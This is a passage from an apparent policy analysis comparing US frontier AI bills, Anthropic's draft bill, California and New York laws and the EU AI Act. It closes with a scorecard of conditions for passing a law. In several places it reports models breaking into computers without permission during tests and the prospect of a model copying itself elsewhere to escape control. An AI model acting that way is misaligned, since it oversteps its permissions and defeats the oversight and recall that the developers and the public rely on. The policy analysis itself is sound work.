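| FRONTIER Act, July | Private verifiers with a federal licence | Emergency order from the commerce secretary | Displaces those on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act, November | Independent verifiers | Commerce Department can block it | Keeps stronger ones |
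| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | Release requires approval | Keeps stronger ones |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce secretary can block it | Keeps stronger ones |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Energy Department, with help from third parties | No sale until the model meets federal criteria | Does not displace them |
| Anthropic's draft | Private evaluators who certify themselves | Court order | Displaces frontier AI laws |

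The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan explains how verification would have worked under the July bill. Any developer that had revenue above $5 billion and had spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years would have to hire a verifier, who could see unredacted records at any time. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model's development or use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only on new evidence. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day.

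This is a verification duty, but the developer would choose and pay its verifier, as Enron chose and paid Arthur Andersen. As the main safeguard, a new official in the Commerce Department would license and oversee the verifiers. Congress's auditors would also report each year on whether the verifiers were independent of the industry.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to his announcement, carried by Targeted News Service. Like the revised FRONTIER Act, the bill relies on outside verifiers, but it would also require developers to get permission before releasing an advanced model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) note in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Its verifiers could say whether a company was following its own plan, but not whether the plan met a government standard.

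The SAFE AI Act would avoid the problem of paid verifiers by placing government evaluators inside the companies. They would test models before release and before companies used them internally, which matters because the Hugging Face breach happened during a test. The bill would make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to third parties, and would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. One of its three sponsors, Celeste Maloy of Utah, is a Republican. She said the bill "brings in an outside set of eyes to check their work" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months.

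Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the AI Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025, before any of the break-ins. The bill would create a testing programme in the Energy Department in which specialists would attack a model to find its weaknesses (Nextgov, *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market*, 2025). The programme is partly a way to learn what a permanent law should require. Within 360 days, the department would have to recommend to Congress a system of federal oversight, which could include licensing or a new agency (MIRI, *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*).

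### Anthropic's draft

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares it unfavourably with the July FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's bill would require outside evaluations, but evaluators would need no licence and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at LawAI, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

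To stop a dangerous model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the department's judgement or the evaluator's. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not require the court to weigh the harm of not blocking it. State legislatures and courts could not suspend a model over catastrophic risk.

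A court could protect a company from officials who wanted to punish it for political reasons, and Hashim agrees that the administration has targeted Anthropic. But a judge could provide that protection by reviewing an emergency order quickly after the government issued it, as under the July FRONTIER Act, instead of having to approve it first. The draft does go further than the July bill on companies' security and on models that escape containment. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

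### Duties already in force

Preemption matters because states have moved faster than Congress. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and to report on each new frontier model when they release it. They generally have 15 days to tell the state's emergency services office about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

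New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, two days before the new Congress meets. It imposes similar publication duties, shortens the normal deadline for incident reports to 72 hours, and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Neither state requires an outside audit. Both laws make some voluntary promises legally binding, so a developer that violates its published plan breaks the law. But officials would usually have to learn of the violation from the company or a whistleblower.

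The European Union comes closer to a verification duty. Since August 2025 its AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. The National Law Review reported that a July 2026 amendment postponed the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028.

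The United States has no federal equivalent. In June, President Trump signed an order creating voluntary government reviews of new models (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord that promised independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball describes this as continued self-regulation (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). On 3 December, the White House and the companies set the first deadlines. The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, with dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026).

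These audits could be useful, and the companies may have them well before any federal bill would require them. But the accord is nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), so nobody can fine a company that misses a date or ignores its auditor. The accord could also weaken the case for a law by letting opponents say the problem is already being handled.

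### From a draft to a vote

Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*), but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Johnson said that month that Congress should "not smother American innovation", and the House left for a six-week recess.

Bills that have not become law expire when the old Congress ends, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them in January. Democrats will then decide which bills get a vote, but most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a Trump veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Attaching AI rules to a must-pass bill would be the most promising route, although AI developers don't depend on any renewal like that of the FDA's fees.

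Preemption is another difficulty. Republican sponsors of the July bill wanted one national standard instead of a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). That aim is reasonable for models that people use everywhere, and the bill offered audits that California and New York do not require. But Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed and still thought its preemption clause made it harmful overall. The June clause would have expired after three years, whereas Trahan's summary of the July bill mentions no expiry date.

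Trahan's November version keeps stronger state laws. Obernolte has not formally joined it, but he and Trahan are still talking. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were meanwhile working on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would also preempt state laws. A similar dispute over preemption helped stall the general privacy law.

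### Acting before a disaster

Advocates of early action think the break-ins and employees' warnings are enough to justify acting now. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than a dozen other organisations asked the Senate for mandatory independent audits and government-written safety standards. Schiff (2026) argues in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that Congress let social media companies regulate themselves and should not repeat the mistake.

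Their best argument is that lawmakers may not be able to respond after the harm is done. Regulators could ground the 737 MAX and Merck could withdraw Vioxx, but nobody can be sure of recalling a model that has copied itself onto other computers. The law would also be slow to take effect. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act the day after a disaster, most of its protections would still be 18 months away. The argument requires only a modest chance of a very large and irreversible harm, so it holds even if Jacob Coxon's forecast of human extinction is wrong.

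Some sceptics dismiss the danger, while others doubt that anyone yet knows how to regulate it. Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world "a HOAX". The break-ins show that developers have lost control of models during tests, but they don't disprove his claim, since stealing access to a website is far less serious than taking over the world.

The case that rules are premature is stronger. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the risk evaluations and audits in OpenAI's proposed federal framework depended on methods "that do not yet exist". An auditor without an agreed test might approve a dangerous model and give the public false confidence. Congress might also write today's tests into law just as new models make them obsolete. Sam Altman told lawmakers in June that they should fund testing instead of requiring approval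 for each model. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act's controls cost more than expected, which also supports some caution.

But Congress could act now without writing a specific test into law. It could give inspectors access to records and require companies to report incidents, since neither depends on measuring catastrophic risk accurately, and let an agency write detailed standards later. These rules would make it easier to catch a company that hid a failed test, even if experts disagreed about what the test meant.

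Other critics suspect that developers who ask for regulation want to write it themselves. Philip Morris and the large meatpackers both accepted regulation on terms that suited them. In AI, the clearest reason for suspicion is Anthropic's draft, because several of its terms would have made the company harder to regulate. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thinks Anthropic fears enforcement against itself more than weak enforcement against everyone.

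The AI bills fit less well with the usual theory that large companies want rules in order to burden small competitors. The July FRONTIER Act reserved its toughest duties for the few largest developers. Companies also disagree about what they want, and Altman's opposition to model approvals conflicts directly with the MONITOR Act. As with the meatpackers, the companies are more likely to influence particular clauses, such as who licenses the auditor, than whether a law passes.

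### Has opinion divided by party?

Public opinion on AI has not settled along party lines as it has on climate change. Hawley and Blumenthal have worked together for more than a year, and Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, have a bill that would require an emergency shutdown mechanism. Moran argues that his party should answer voters' worries with safeguards. Hashim and colleagues describe a poll for the newsletter Transformer, which found that voters want the next president to support slowing AI down. Transformer favours stricter AI regulation, but the bipartisan bills are independent evidence that Republicans have not settled on opposing such regulation.

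That could change quickly. Trump's September post compared warnings about AI to the Russia investigation and his impeachments, inviting Republicans to see the warnings as another partisan attack. If a Democratic Congress investigated AI mainly to embarrass the administration, Republicans would have more reason to see them that way.

### The seven conditions

The marks below describe the United States in early December 2026.

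| Condition | Mark | Evidence | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticated documents | Partial | OpenAI's own report lists missed warnings, and reporters have seen staff emails | Publication of dated internal records showing what executives knew |
| Identifiable victims | Partial | Bereaved families in chatbot cases, but only hacked organisations in the break-ins | Serious harm to named people from a frontier model |
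| A broken standard | Partial | Models entered computers without permission, but no known legal duty covered how companies monitored the tests | A finding that a developer broke its published safety plan or misled the public |
| An investigator with compulsory powers | Present | The FTC has issued subpoenas, and Democrats gain them in Congress on 3 January | A private settlement, or committees that pursue only Nvidia, would weaken it |
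| A drafted remedy with a route to passage | Partial | Several detailed bills, but no agreed text and a president who can veto one | A deal on preemption and a place in a must-pass bill |
| A body able to enforce the law | Partial | California can impose penalties and New York soon will, but no federal agency has a mandate for frontier safety | A federal regulator with inspectors, funding and access to company records |
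| Opinion not yet fixed by party | Present | Republicans and Democrats sponsor bills together despite Trump's opposition | Party-line votes, or an inquiry that one party dismisses as an attack, would weaken it |
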